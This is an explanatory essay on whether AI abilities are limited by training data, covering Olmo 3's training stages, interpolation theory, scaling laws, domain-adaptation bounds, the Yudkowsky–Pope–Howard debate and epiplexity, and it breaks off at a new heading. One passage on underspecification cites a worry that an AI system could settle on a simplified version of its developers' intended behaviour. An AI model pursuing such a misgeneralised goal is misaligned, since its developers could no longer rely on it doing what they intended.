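# Whether AI Capabilities Are Bounded by Training Data, and What That Implies for Superintelligence

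## What it means for capabilities to be bounded by training data

A machine-learning model gets its abilities from examples. Engineers choose the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it, but nobody writes down the rules by which it translates a sentence or repairs a program. The procedure derives those rules, or something equivalent, from the training data. People disagree about how far the resulting abilities can extend beyond the examples. Some hold that an AI system is good at what its data covers and at little else, while others hold that a system that has learned sufficiently general methods can apply them to problems far outside its data. The answer affects forecasts of superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task.

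Much of the disagreement comes from the word "bounded", which covers both weak and strong claims. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

### How developers make a language model

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, go through several stages of training that use different kinds of data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data along with the models. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the stages in order.

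Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. For Olmo 3, this stage took 5.93 trillion tokens, by the count in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). A further 150 billion went into midtraining, which continues the same exercise on more specialised material and longer documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular habit of answering questions.

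Post-training then used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts together with good answers. Preference tuning gives it pairs of answers of which one is better. In reinforcement learning the data is a set of prompts plus a verifier, a procedure that scores an answer as right or wrong, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The model writes many attempts, the verifier scores them, and the training procedure makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, the developers discarded prompts that the model already solved too often, because those gave it too little to learn from. (A prompt that it never solves has the same defect.)

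In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text that it wrote itself. The Olmo developers also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on synthetic data for post-training. The phrase "the people who produced its data" therefore describes these later stages rather poorly, though it fits pretraining. The later stages have also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of scientists, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training.

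### Three digits and six

Suppose a model's training text contains many three-digit additions, such as 453 + 287, but no six-digit additions. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the text might contain all of them, and the model might get every one right. It could have learned to add column by column and carry, or it could have learned an enormous table of answers. Both methods give the same answer for every addition in the training text. They differ only on six-digit additions, where there are a million times as many pairs and the table has no entries.

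The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. In this example, it gives six-digit sums a probability of zero, which makes them *out-of-distribution*, a term for inputs or tasks that are absent or very rare in the training distribution. But how new a six-digit sum is depends on how difference is measured. Its number of digits is new, but its individual column steps are not. Each column adds two digits and perhaps a carry, which makes 200 possible cases, and three-digit sums already contain all of them. At the level of column steps, the only new requirement is doing six in a row.

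*Data coverage* is the range of skills and kinds of situation that the data contain. Another billion three-digit sums would increase the quantity of data but not its coverage. If the model has also learned, from different text, how to split a long number into blocks of three, it might combine the two skills to solve the six-digit sum. Solving a new task by combining separately learned skills is called *compositional generalisation*. If the model still needs some six-digit examples, the fewer it needs, the higher its *sample efficiency*.

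The *data manifold* is a more geometrical idea. Most possible strings of characters are gibberish, and real data lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions than the space of everything one could type. (Some theorists derive from the dimension of that surface how fast a model's errors shrink as its data grows.)

Then there is the question of what it means to say that a model "can" do something. Perhaps it fails when someone asks for the six-digit answer outright and succeeds when the prompt tells it to write out the columns. In that case the ability was there and the prompt brought it out, which researchers call *elicitation*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, gave nearly this example in 2023 in the *Full Transcript* of his appearance on the Bankless podcast: ChatGPT, as it then was, did long multiplication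 badly until it got the right instructions. Repeated tries blur the matter further. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

so a model that gets a sum right 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one right answer in a hundred. That is worth a lot to somebody who can pick out the right one, and very little to anybody else. Addition happens to be easy to check, and so it counts as a task with *labelled data*, which here means examples paired with a correct answer or a reliable score, including tasks whose results a program can check automatically.

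Real models show an *uneven capability profile*, or jaggedness: they perform well in some domains and poorly in others that people find no harder. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the 2026 safety report, mentions models that excel in complex contexts but have trouble counting objects. One would expect this unevenness if data coverage set the limits, but also if architecture or missing information in the prompt did, so the pattern alone does little to show which is responsible.

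### Three claims and what would count against them

The simplest claim is that performance falls as tasks move away from the training data. In its strong form, the claim is that a model cannot do tasks outside its training distribution, so a model trained only on three-digit sums would do no better than guessing on six-digit ones. The weak form is that the model does worse on such tasks, and that recovering the lost performance takes much more data, computation or human help. One well-documented case of a model scoring far above chance on six-digit sums, with none in its training data, would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to refute, partly because longer sums are harder even for a model that has trained on them. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time will get about 97% of three-digit sums right and 94% of six-digit ones, even if neither length is new to it. A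 fair test would therefore compare the three-digit model with a second model trained on six-digit sums. If the two score alike on six-digit sums using the same amount of data, computation and human help, then distance from the training data did not hurt the first model's performance.

A separate claim is that a model cannot outperform the people who produced its data. In the strong form, a model cannot exceed the level of the best contributor. In the weak form, it can, but only with considerable extra resources, such as a verifier and a great deal of search. Suppose that everyone whose sums appear in the training text gets one in twenty wrong. A model that scored 99% on new three-digit sums would outperform them all and refute the strong form. If it did so straight from pretraining, with no verifier, it would also count against the weak form. A test has to specify beforehand whether the model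 is being compared with the average contributor or the best one, since beating the average is much easier. A chess program that learns only from games against itself is not a counterexample, because no people produced its data. Part of the dispute is about whether predicting human text well takes more ability than writing it did.

Another version of the claim is that a skill without labelled data is hard to train, elicit or measure. Judging whether a research question deserves a year's work is one such skill, because assessments come late and assessors disagree. "Without labelled data" here means without a reliable score for the skill, since pretraining always provides some training signal through next-token prediction. On the strong form of the claim, a model cannot acquire such a skill. On the weak form, developers can train it but need far more resources, especially expert judgement. To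 refute the strong form, developers would have to keep every score for a skill out of training and then find that the model does well on a test that independent judges trust. Evidence against the weak form would be hard-to-score skills improving as fast as checkable ones with the same resources. But any such test is itself a reliable score, so evidence can only come from skills that somebody can measure. For all other skills, the strong form cannot be refuted and is correspondingly empty.

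A model could support one of these claims and refute another. The three-digit model might be more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training sums and still fail at six-digit sums. Superhuman accuracy therefore doesn't show whether performance falls with distance from the data, and arguments about superintelligence go wrong when they treat evidence of the first as evidence about the second.

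### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" settles little

Sceptics often argue that neural networks interpolate between training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Both terms have exact geometrical definitions, but these are of little help here.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual definition of interpolation and extrapolation, which treats each training example as a point in space. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of those points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting at a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

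They then drew on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about random points in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to one if the number of examples exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to zero if it falls short. As a rough guide, the threshold is 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and $6\times10^{27}$ at 200. An image in CIFAR, a standard collection of thumbnail photographs, has 3,072 dimensions. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the intuition that in high dimensions nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its boundary, so a new sample falls outside the hull even when it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

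Interpolation can be unlikely even when the data lie on a manifold with few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with a one-dimensional curve that bends through a larger space. Interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that contains the whole curve, because averages of points on the curve cut across its bends. The researchers also looked at the internal representations of an image network. When they kept 10 of its 512 dimensions, picked at random, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions, 21% did, and with 30, none did.

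In the addition example, whether an unseen sum counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on how sums are represented. If each sum is a pair of numbers on a plane, an unseen 453 + 287 lies among its neighbours, inside the hull. Another common way to feed symbols to a network is to write the sum digit by digit, with a block of ten slots for each digit and a 1 in the right slot. Every distinct sum is then a corner of a many-sided shape, and because no corner is an average of other corners, the same unseen sum falls outside the hull and counts as extrapolation.

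*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) argues that earlier work tested for interpolation in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot took small networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, and used a second network to compress the activity of their last hidden layer. Eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating by the same definition the earlier work had used. But he found no obvious relation between the share of test images inside the hull and a network's accuracy. Closeness to particular training examples predicted accuracy better.

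Although the two papers disagree about which word applies, they agree that hull membership is a poor guide to success. This refutes one argument for the strong claim about distance, namely that networks must fail outside the hull. It does not refute the weak claim, which Bonnasse-Gahot's closeness result gives some support. That result, however, comes only from small image classifiers, which are very different from current language models.

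### Chollet's scale

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a more useful scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. Local generalisation is handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense sampling of examples. For instance, a network trained on many pictures of cats and dogs can sort new ones. Broad generalisation is handling a whole category of tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, across a wide and unknown range of domains. When he wrote, only humans, and possibly other intelligent animals, did this.

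Solving a held-out three-digit sum requires local generalisation, while solving a six-digit sum requires more than that, but far less than the coffee robot's task does.

Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. The difference matters because developers can use data to raise a system's skill at tasks they anticipate. If they expect a test on six-digit sums, they can put a few million of them into the training text, and the score will rise without the system getting any better at handling novelty. That is fine for someone who only needs sums done, but it doesn't work for a task nobody has done yet, because there are no examples to add.

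In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. That no longer describes the range of tasks AI can perform, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks, from producing text and video to operating a computer. But variety is not quite what Chollet was asking for, since a model can perform many tasks simply because its training data contained all of them.

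### Yudkowsky, Pope and Howard

Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree, measured by how much retraining a mind needs before it can do something new. By that standard humans are not fully general, because they are worse at coding than at throwing and running. They are still far more general than other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at a beehive and imagine a dam with the same structure. He argued that people reached the moon because parts of human intelligence work on regularities that hold everywhere, such as steel staying hard. He pictured a mind more general than a human's that could reprogram itself a bit when it met something unfamiliar, and then be as well adapted to it as to anything else. By his standard, a superintelligence must beat any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at all cognitive tasks.

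Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, published a long reply the same year. He argued that evolution gave people a learning process more than particular cognitive skills, and then biased that process towards what mattered for survival. In his view, powerful cognition mostly comes from simple learning processes applied to complex data. He pointed to the transformer, a network design that researchers invented for language and that later learned images, games and audio with almost no changes. He also thought that people already reprogram themselves, which Yudkowsky had reserved for the more general mind. They do it by changing their own training data, as when they read a book on something unfamiliar, ask somebody about it or run an experiment.

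Pope concluded that how easily developers can instil a behavioural tendency in an AI depends largely on how much data there is to demonstrate it. Yudkowsky had proposed testing control over an AI by having it copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells without wrecking the world. Nobody has ever done that, so there are no examples to learn from. Pope would instead train a system on tasks with ample data, such as following instructions and doing science, and then have it work towards the strawberry through many supervised research steps. In his view, data limits the individual skills a system can learn much more than it limits what the system can achieve by combining them.

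The transformer evidence supports only part of this. It shows that one design can learn many kinds of material, given a great deal of each, but not that a learner can do much with a kind it has seen little of. Yudkowsky and Pope's real disagreement is about the second point. For Yudkowsky, a more general mind works out unfamiliar things faster than people do. Pope's learner has to get the data first, at whatever speed books and experiments provide it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far sample efficiency can rise above the human level. Pope expected smoother progress, with systems ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, but he did not infer a ceiling on AI.

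Jeremy Howard is more sceptical. In 2018 he co-created ULMFiT, an early language model that used the now standard recipe: a night of pretraining on Wikipedia with one gaming graphics card, an hour on film reviews, then a few minutes on the final task, where it beat specialised systems. He thinks such models do more than memorise. To fill in the name of the president who vetoed something in 1956, he argues, a model needs the idea of presidents, and so of leaders, and so of people. In a March 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he was asked how this fits with his doubts about creativity. He first gave the strong form of the claim, saying of whether models can extrapolate outside the training distribution, "The answer is no, they can't." A couple of minutes later he gave the weak form, "it can do it, but it won't do it well".

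He bases this on an analogy with fitting a curve to points on a page, where the curve veers off wildly as soon as the points run out. It is easy to see where the points end on a page, but in thousands of dimensions nearly every new input lies outside the hull of the training data, and models still handle many of them well. The analogy therefore needs a different definition of "outside" before anyone can use it to make predictions.

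Howard's strongest example is a C compiler that Anthropic had its model Claude write in the language Rust, without access to any compiler's source code. Howard argues that Claude interpolated between Rust programs and compilers, both plentiful in its training data. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, had told him that the compiler repeated a design mistake that only Lattner had made. Howard's interviewer, Tim Scarfe, countered that Claude also had a large set of tests to check its work against at every step. Howard replied that it did not need them. The repeated mistake is good evidence that this part of the design came from the training data, but much weaker evidence that the rest did.

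Howard also reports that in his own research work, models go from brilliant to "worse than stupid" several times a day, which he attributes to their leaving the training distribution. That may be the cause, but a prompt that omits what Howard knows about his project could produce the same collapse. He also grants that the distribution is so big, with so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody yet knows the limits. If the distribution includes everything that could be assembled from human writing, it is very hard to name a task outside it, and people end up saying that a model "left the distribution" only after it has failed. The claim can be used to predict failures only if someone defines the boundary first, as is possible for three-digit sums when the contents of the training text are known.

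## What learning theory says about going beyond the data

Learning theory can supply the kind of boundary that Howard's claim lacks, because proving a theorem about a learner requires specifying the distribution its examples come from and how to count its errors. Most of the theorems concern new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. If a learner trained on three-digit sums, they apply to a held-out three-digit sum, but theorists can prove much less about how it will do on six-digit sums.

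### How errors shrink with size

A network's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. In many experiments, the loss falls as the network gets bigger, following a power law roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes an explanation for the size of the exponent α.

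In a toy model, a learner has to predict a quantity that varies smoothly over a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1. The learner cuts the cube into N small cubes with sides of length s, so that $N = s^{-d}$, and stores one number for each. Inside a small cube, the true quantity differs from the stored number by at most an amount proportional to s. The squared error is therefore at most proportional to $s^2$, which equals $N^{-2/d}$.

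The learner does better if it stores a sloping line or plane for each small cube. That takes care of the slope and leaves only the curvature, so the error is proportional to $s^2$ and the squared error to $s^4$. Since $s = N^{-1/d}$,

$$L(N) \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}.$$

Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so the case with slopes is the relevant one. The exponent is the same for cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, but cross-entropy falls towards a floor above zero, set by the unpredictability of the text.

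Extending the toy model to real networks is a conjecture. Real inputs have thousands of dimensions, which would make α tiny. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network first maps its inputs onto the data manifold, so d is the dimension of the manifold, which is much smaller. Ten times the parameters would then cut the loss to about 32% of its original value if d is 8 (α = 0.5), but only to about 79% if d is 40 (α = 0.1). Halving the loss takes four times the parameters at d = 8 and 1,024 times at d = 40.

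To test this, they trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, whose number of inputs they varied from 2 to 19. The dimension measured inside the students matched 4/α almost exactly. Language models fitted less well. Their exponent of about 0.076 would imply a dimension of 53, but the dimension measured from the activity inside GPT-type models was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, which strictly gives only a lower limit on α. The exponent can be higher if, for instance, a task splits into independent parts, because a network can then learn each part separately and only the dimension of the largest part matters. But the theory considerably underestimates how fast language models improve with size.

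*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the number of training examples, D. The distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks in proportion to $D^{-1/d}$. If the correct answer and the model's prediction both change only gradually between points, the error must shrink too. Halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or 256 times as many at d = 8 and about a trillion times as many at d = 40.

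Bahri and colleagues call this pattern resolution-limited. It appears when either data or parameters are scarce and the other is plentiful. In the pattern they call variance-limited, one of the two stays fixed while the other becomes very large, and the gap between the loss and its limiting value shrinks in proportion to 1/D or to 1 over the network's width, regardless of the data. Each pattern can occur with either data or parameters, which makes four regimes, and they found all four in experiments. On standard image datasets, though, the link between exponent and dimension was less clear than in the teacher-student experiments.

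The derivation assumes that training and test examples come from the same manifold. A million more three-digit sums bring a new three-digit sum closer to its nearest training example, but they leave 453,000 + 287,000 about as far from one as before. A loss curve that has fallen smoothly for years is therefore good evidence about a model's performance on text like its training text, but very little evidence about its performance on anything else.

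It is also not evidence of failure elsewhere. If each pair of numbers to be added is a point on a plane, and their sum is the height above that point, the correct answers form a flat sheet. A learner that fitted this sheet exactly with one flat piece would add every pair correctly, however far the pair was from the examples.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when the distribution does change. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users (the source domain) and then has to work for a new user, whose email is different (the target domain). The filter is a rule h, which the learner picks from some class of possible rules H. They proved that

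$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

On the left is the target error, the share of the new user's messages that the filter gets wrong. The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is its error on the source. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the two collections of email look to rules in the class. Take any two rules and compare how often they disagree on source messages with how often they disagree on target messages. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those rates that any pair of rules can produce. Finally, λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in the class can achieve. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a limited sample.)

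Let h\* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the gap. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus the gap plus λ, which is the sum of h\*'s errors on the source and the target. For example, a filter with 2% source error, a gap of 10 percentage points and a λ of 1% makes at most 13% errors on the new user's email.

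The divergence depends only on the messages, not their labels, so one can estimate it before anybody knows which of the new user's messages are spam. This essentially means training a classifier to tell the two collections apart and measuring how well it does. People who talk about "leaving the distribution" usually don't offer a measure like this. But finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most classes of rules, so in practice people have to approximate.

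The theorem gives only an upper bound on error, and the actual error may be much lower, so it cannot prove that a learner will fail. Suppose the task is to judge whether a written sum is correct, the source contains only three-digit sums, and the target contains only six-digit ones. A rich class of rules includes both the correct checker and a rule that agrees with it on every three-digit sum but contradicts it on every six-digit one. These two rules never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so the gap is 100 percentage points. The theorem then guarantees only that each rule's error on the target is at most 100%, although the correct checker's error is 0% and the other rule's is 100%.

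A large λ, however, does prove failure. No rule can bring the total error below λ, so a rule with source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ must have a target error of at least $\lambda - \epsilon_S(h)$. λ would be large if the new user wanted exactly the newsletters that everyone else reports as spam, and nothing in a message revealed whose inbox it was in. Large networks can represent so many rules that λ is probably large only when labels conflict in this way. But that same range of rules also raises the divergence, as it did with the sums. The theorem will therefore seldom prove either success or failure for the networks people argue about.

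Ben-David and colleagues also covered the case where the new user has labelled a few messages. The more weight the learner gives those messages, the less the divergence and λ matter. This result fits the weak form of the claim about distance.

### Rules that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

The two checkers illustrate a general problem. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules, and some of those rules disagree about everything outside the set. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem, called underspecification, in relation to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. The paper argues that two networks can do equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways, so good training performance does not reveal how a network will behave in new conditions. Its behavior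 there depends on which of the fitting rules the learning method favors.

A common assumption is that learners prefer simple rules. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, make it exact by measuring a rule's simplicity as the number of bits it takes to write down. Their idealised learner always picks the shortest rule that fits its examples. Short rules are scarce, since at most $2^k$ of them have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong in a share ε of cases gets through n random examples without a mistake with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any of the few short, bad rules survives. If the true rule takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the chosen rule is at most

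$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the error rate is 0.7%. The bound depends only weakly on how many rules the learner could choose from. Making a finite class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the calculation. This helps explain why very large, flexible networks can learn from limited data.

But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution. Yang and colleagues give the example of a learner that has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. It trains on every string of up to four characters, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that counts. The learner picks the list, scores perfectly in training, and then wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut.

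Wider data coverage would change this. If the training strings were up to 40 characters long, the list would need 20 entries totaling 420 characters, and counting would be the shorter rule. In the addition example, a table of all 810,000 three-digit sums takes almost nine million bits, while the 200 column cases take under 1,000 bits, plus a little for the procedure that applies them column by column. A learner that prefers short rules should therefore learn the column method instead of the table. But "repeat for three columns" and "repeat until the digits run out" both fit the data and are about equally long, so a preference for short rules may not settle whether the method continues past the third column.

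Yang and colleagues use this framework to compare two ways for a language model to work through a problem in steps. An ordinary model reads everything it has written so far. A recursive model works on each subproblem in a fresh context containing only that subproblem, then passes back only the answer. The ordinary model could learn to ignore the irrelevant text. They prove that it can imitate the recursive model with only a constant factor more parameters, so the two have much the same guarantees on the training distribution.

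The ordinary and recursive models can behave differently outside the training distribution. For example, the result of an inner step might equal the final answer throughout the training data, and copying it takes a shorter rule than computing the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that if the ordinary model's rule is shorter than every rule that fits the training data by reading only the subproblem, then the model gets at least one training subproblem wrong when shown that subproblem alone. If it got them all right, its own rule would be one of those fitting rules, so it could not be shorter than all of them. A recursive model that fits the training data cannot fail in this way, though the proof does not cover subproblems absent from training. Their experiments on small networks are consistent with this result, as the ordinary model did far worse on longer problems.

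Both models receive the same worked examples and differ only in how much of the text they can access at each step. How far an ability extends therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and no one could determine it just from a list of what the training set contains.

Real training does not search for the shortest rule, of course. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. In this theory, a solution with average loss ℓ and complexity c has a cost of about

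$$n\,\ell + c \ln n$$

after n examples, and the solution with the lowest cost wins. With few examples, a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. If the accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a complexity higher by 5, for instance, the simple one wins until there are about 55,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that an AI system could settle in this way on a simplified version of what its developers intended, even when the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

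The simpler solution is sometimes the more general one. In one experiment they cite, transformers learning a form of regression first approached a general method, which was simpler, and then moved on to memorising. With the strings of zeros and ones, the memorised list was simpler. So a preference for simplicity may help or hurt outside the data, depending on which kind of solution is simpler for those data. The theory also describes Bayesian inference, and the procedures developers use to train networks may not find the same solutions.

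### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue for a much firmer limit in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They hold that a large language model can only recombine or interpolate what was in its training data. In their view, its knowledge is "strictly confined" within a boundary set by the date of its latest training data, the statistical patterns it has learned, and the *support* of the training data, which is the set of points to which the data's distribution gives some probability. A task lies beyond the Novelty Horizon if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of that support, causal reasoning that the learned patterns do not encode, or information from after the cutoff date.

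The problem is that they use the support of the *empirical* distribution, which contains only the examples in the training data, rather than the support of the distribution those examples came from. If 453 + 287 is missing from the data, it has an empirical probability of zero and lies outside the support, even if the data contains 800,000 other three-digit sums. The same is true of a photograph that an image classifier has never seen, or the next exercise in a schoolchild's textbook. Every learner with finite experience is outside its support whenever it meets something new, and many still answer correctly. The claim that a learner is "confined to the support" is therefore false if it means that the learner fails outside it. The claim could mean only that the learner had no other examples to learn from, but that is true of everything that learns and implies no limit on language models.

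Kimuya and colleagues partly avoid this by loosening the definition. For continuous data, they let the support include the region around the examples, and they use the convex hull for the horizon itself. But this brings back the problem Balestriero and colleagues pointed out, that in high dimensions even inputs that networks handle well nearly always fall outside the hull. The result also depends on the choice of representation, and Kimuya and colleagues say only that it should be "an appropriate vector space".

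A statistical learner can sometimes extrapolate beyond its hull. A straight line fitted to measurements of the current through an ordinary resistor between 0 and 1 volt will predict the current at 2 volts very well, as long as the resistor obeys Ohm's law, because the line's built-in assumption is right. Whether a language model's assumptions are right for a given task is an empirical question, but the definition of the horizon doesn't leave it open, because it places a task beyond the horizon if and only if the model "cannot reliably perform" it.

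The condition about causal reasoning is also hard to test, because the only way to find out which patterns a model has learned is to see what it can do. Kimuya and colleagues add that anyone who claims a future model has crossed the horizon must show that its architecture has changed fundamentally, "not merely improved benchmark scores". A success by an ordinary language model would therefore count as proof that the task had been inside the horizon all along. The condition about dates is the most reasonable of the three, because reasoning alone cannot reveal the result of a measurement that nobody had made, although a model can still calculate the date of a future eclipse.

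They also asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a script that would generate data for a short circuit with clamping diodes, and compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. Real voltage and current sensors each add their own noise, so real readings never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical misfit in the real data was about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data it was $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, which is only rounding error, because the script had calculated one quantity from the other.

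This first prompt gave only the voltages and currents, so the model had no way to know about the diodes. A second prompt gave the full experimental procedure, including the parts list, and was the more informative test. The model still did badly, with every voltage below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect. That is a real failure, but its cause is less clear. Simulation scripts routinely add separate noise to separate measurements, so the model had probably seen this done many times. Whatever the cause, results from one circuit and one class of model could not establish a limit on language models in general.

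### What computation can add

Behind the Novelty Horizon is a more defensible intuition that training cannot get more out of data than the data contain. Information theory appears to support it. It is a standard result that no deterministic procedure can increase the information in its input, as Claude Shannon defined the term. By this reasoning, a model that trains on synthetic examples it wrote itself should gain nothing.

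Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that this holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power, which can immediately work out every consequence of what it knows. An observer with limited time can learn something from seeing those consequences written down. Suppose our three-digit model has learned to add column by column but can't add six columns without writing out the steps. It could work through six-digit sums that way, train on the results, and learn to give the answers directly, even though the sums contain nothing new in Shannon's sense.

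To measure what a limited observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the possible datasets. They pick the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of the data X, counting the length of the program itself and the bits still needed to specify the data once one has the program:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\bigl\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\bigr\}.$$

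The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other can. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

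They prove, under the standard assumption that secure pseudorandom generators exist, that computation can create information of the random kind. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. By Shannon's measure, a million-bit string generated from a 256-bit seed contains 256 bits of information. But to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the seed, it appears to contain nearly a million bits. This extra information isn't much use to a learner, since the string has no pattern to learn.

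The evidence on structure is experimental. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule updates it based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates. The rules they compared are almost equally short to write down, but the models learned very different amounts from them. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the researchers estimate that the models acquired a lot of structure.

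Even the order of the data affects what a model learns. When a chess record gives the moves first and the final position afterwards, the model can work out the position by applying each move in turn. Finzi and colleagues reversed the order, so the model had to predict the moves from the final position. Its predictions got worse, but its estimated epiplexity rose, presumably because the task required a richer representation of the board. With little computing power, the difference between the two orders disappeared.

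This is good evidence against the idea that a model can learn only what people put into its data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few lines of code generate patterns that move and collide in regular ways. An observer too slow to simulate every cell can predict better by learning the kinds of patterns and how they behave, none of which appears in the code. Programs that master chess by playing against themselves, given only the rules, gain knowledge in a similar way.

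How much a learner can gain is less certain. Finzi and colleagues' only general proof that high-epiplexity data exist allows for epiplexity to grow as slowly as the logarithm of the data's size, far below what they see in some natural data. Their estimates come from training curves and depend on how well they tuned the networks. They also stress that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular unfamiliar task, since the structure a model picks up may be irrelevant to it. Computation can only derive what follows from the data and rules a learner already has. Somebody had to measure the noise of the particular sensor in Kimuya and colleagues' circuit, for example, because computation could not have supplied it.

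## Whether a model can outperform the people who wrote its data

Finzi and colleagues showed that a learner with limited computing power can get more out of data than anyone deliberately put in. Many people nevertheless believe that a model trained to predict human text can never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it needs something like these premises:

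1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting its training text, so the model develops only abilities that help with prediction.
2. People produced the text.
3. Predicting what a person writes takes no more ability than writing it.
4. Predicting the whole collection takes no more ability than its ablest contributor has.
5. When people use the model, it writes what it predicts, so its output is no better than the text.

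If the first four premises are true, the model never acquires an ability that the most capable writer lacked. The last premise would limit the model's output even if the model did acquire such an ability.

The argument leaves out the stages of training after pretraining, but people still make it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, is a recent attempt to refute it.

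### Predicting is often harder than writing

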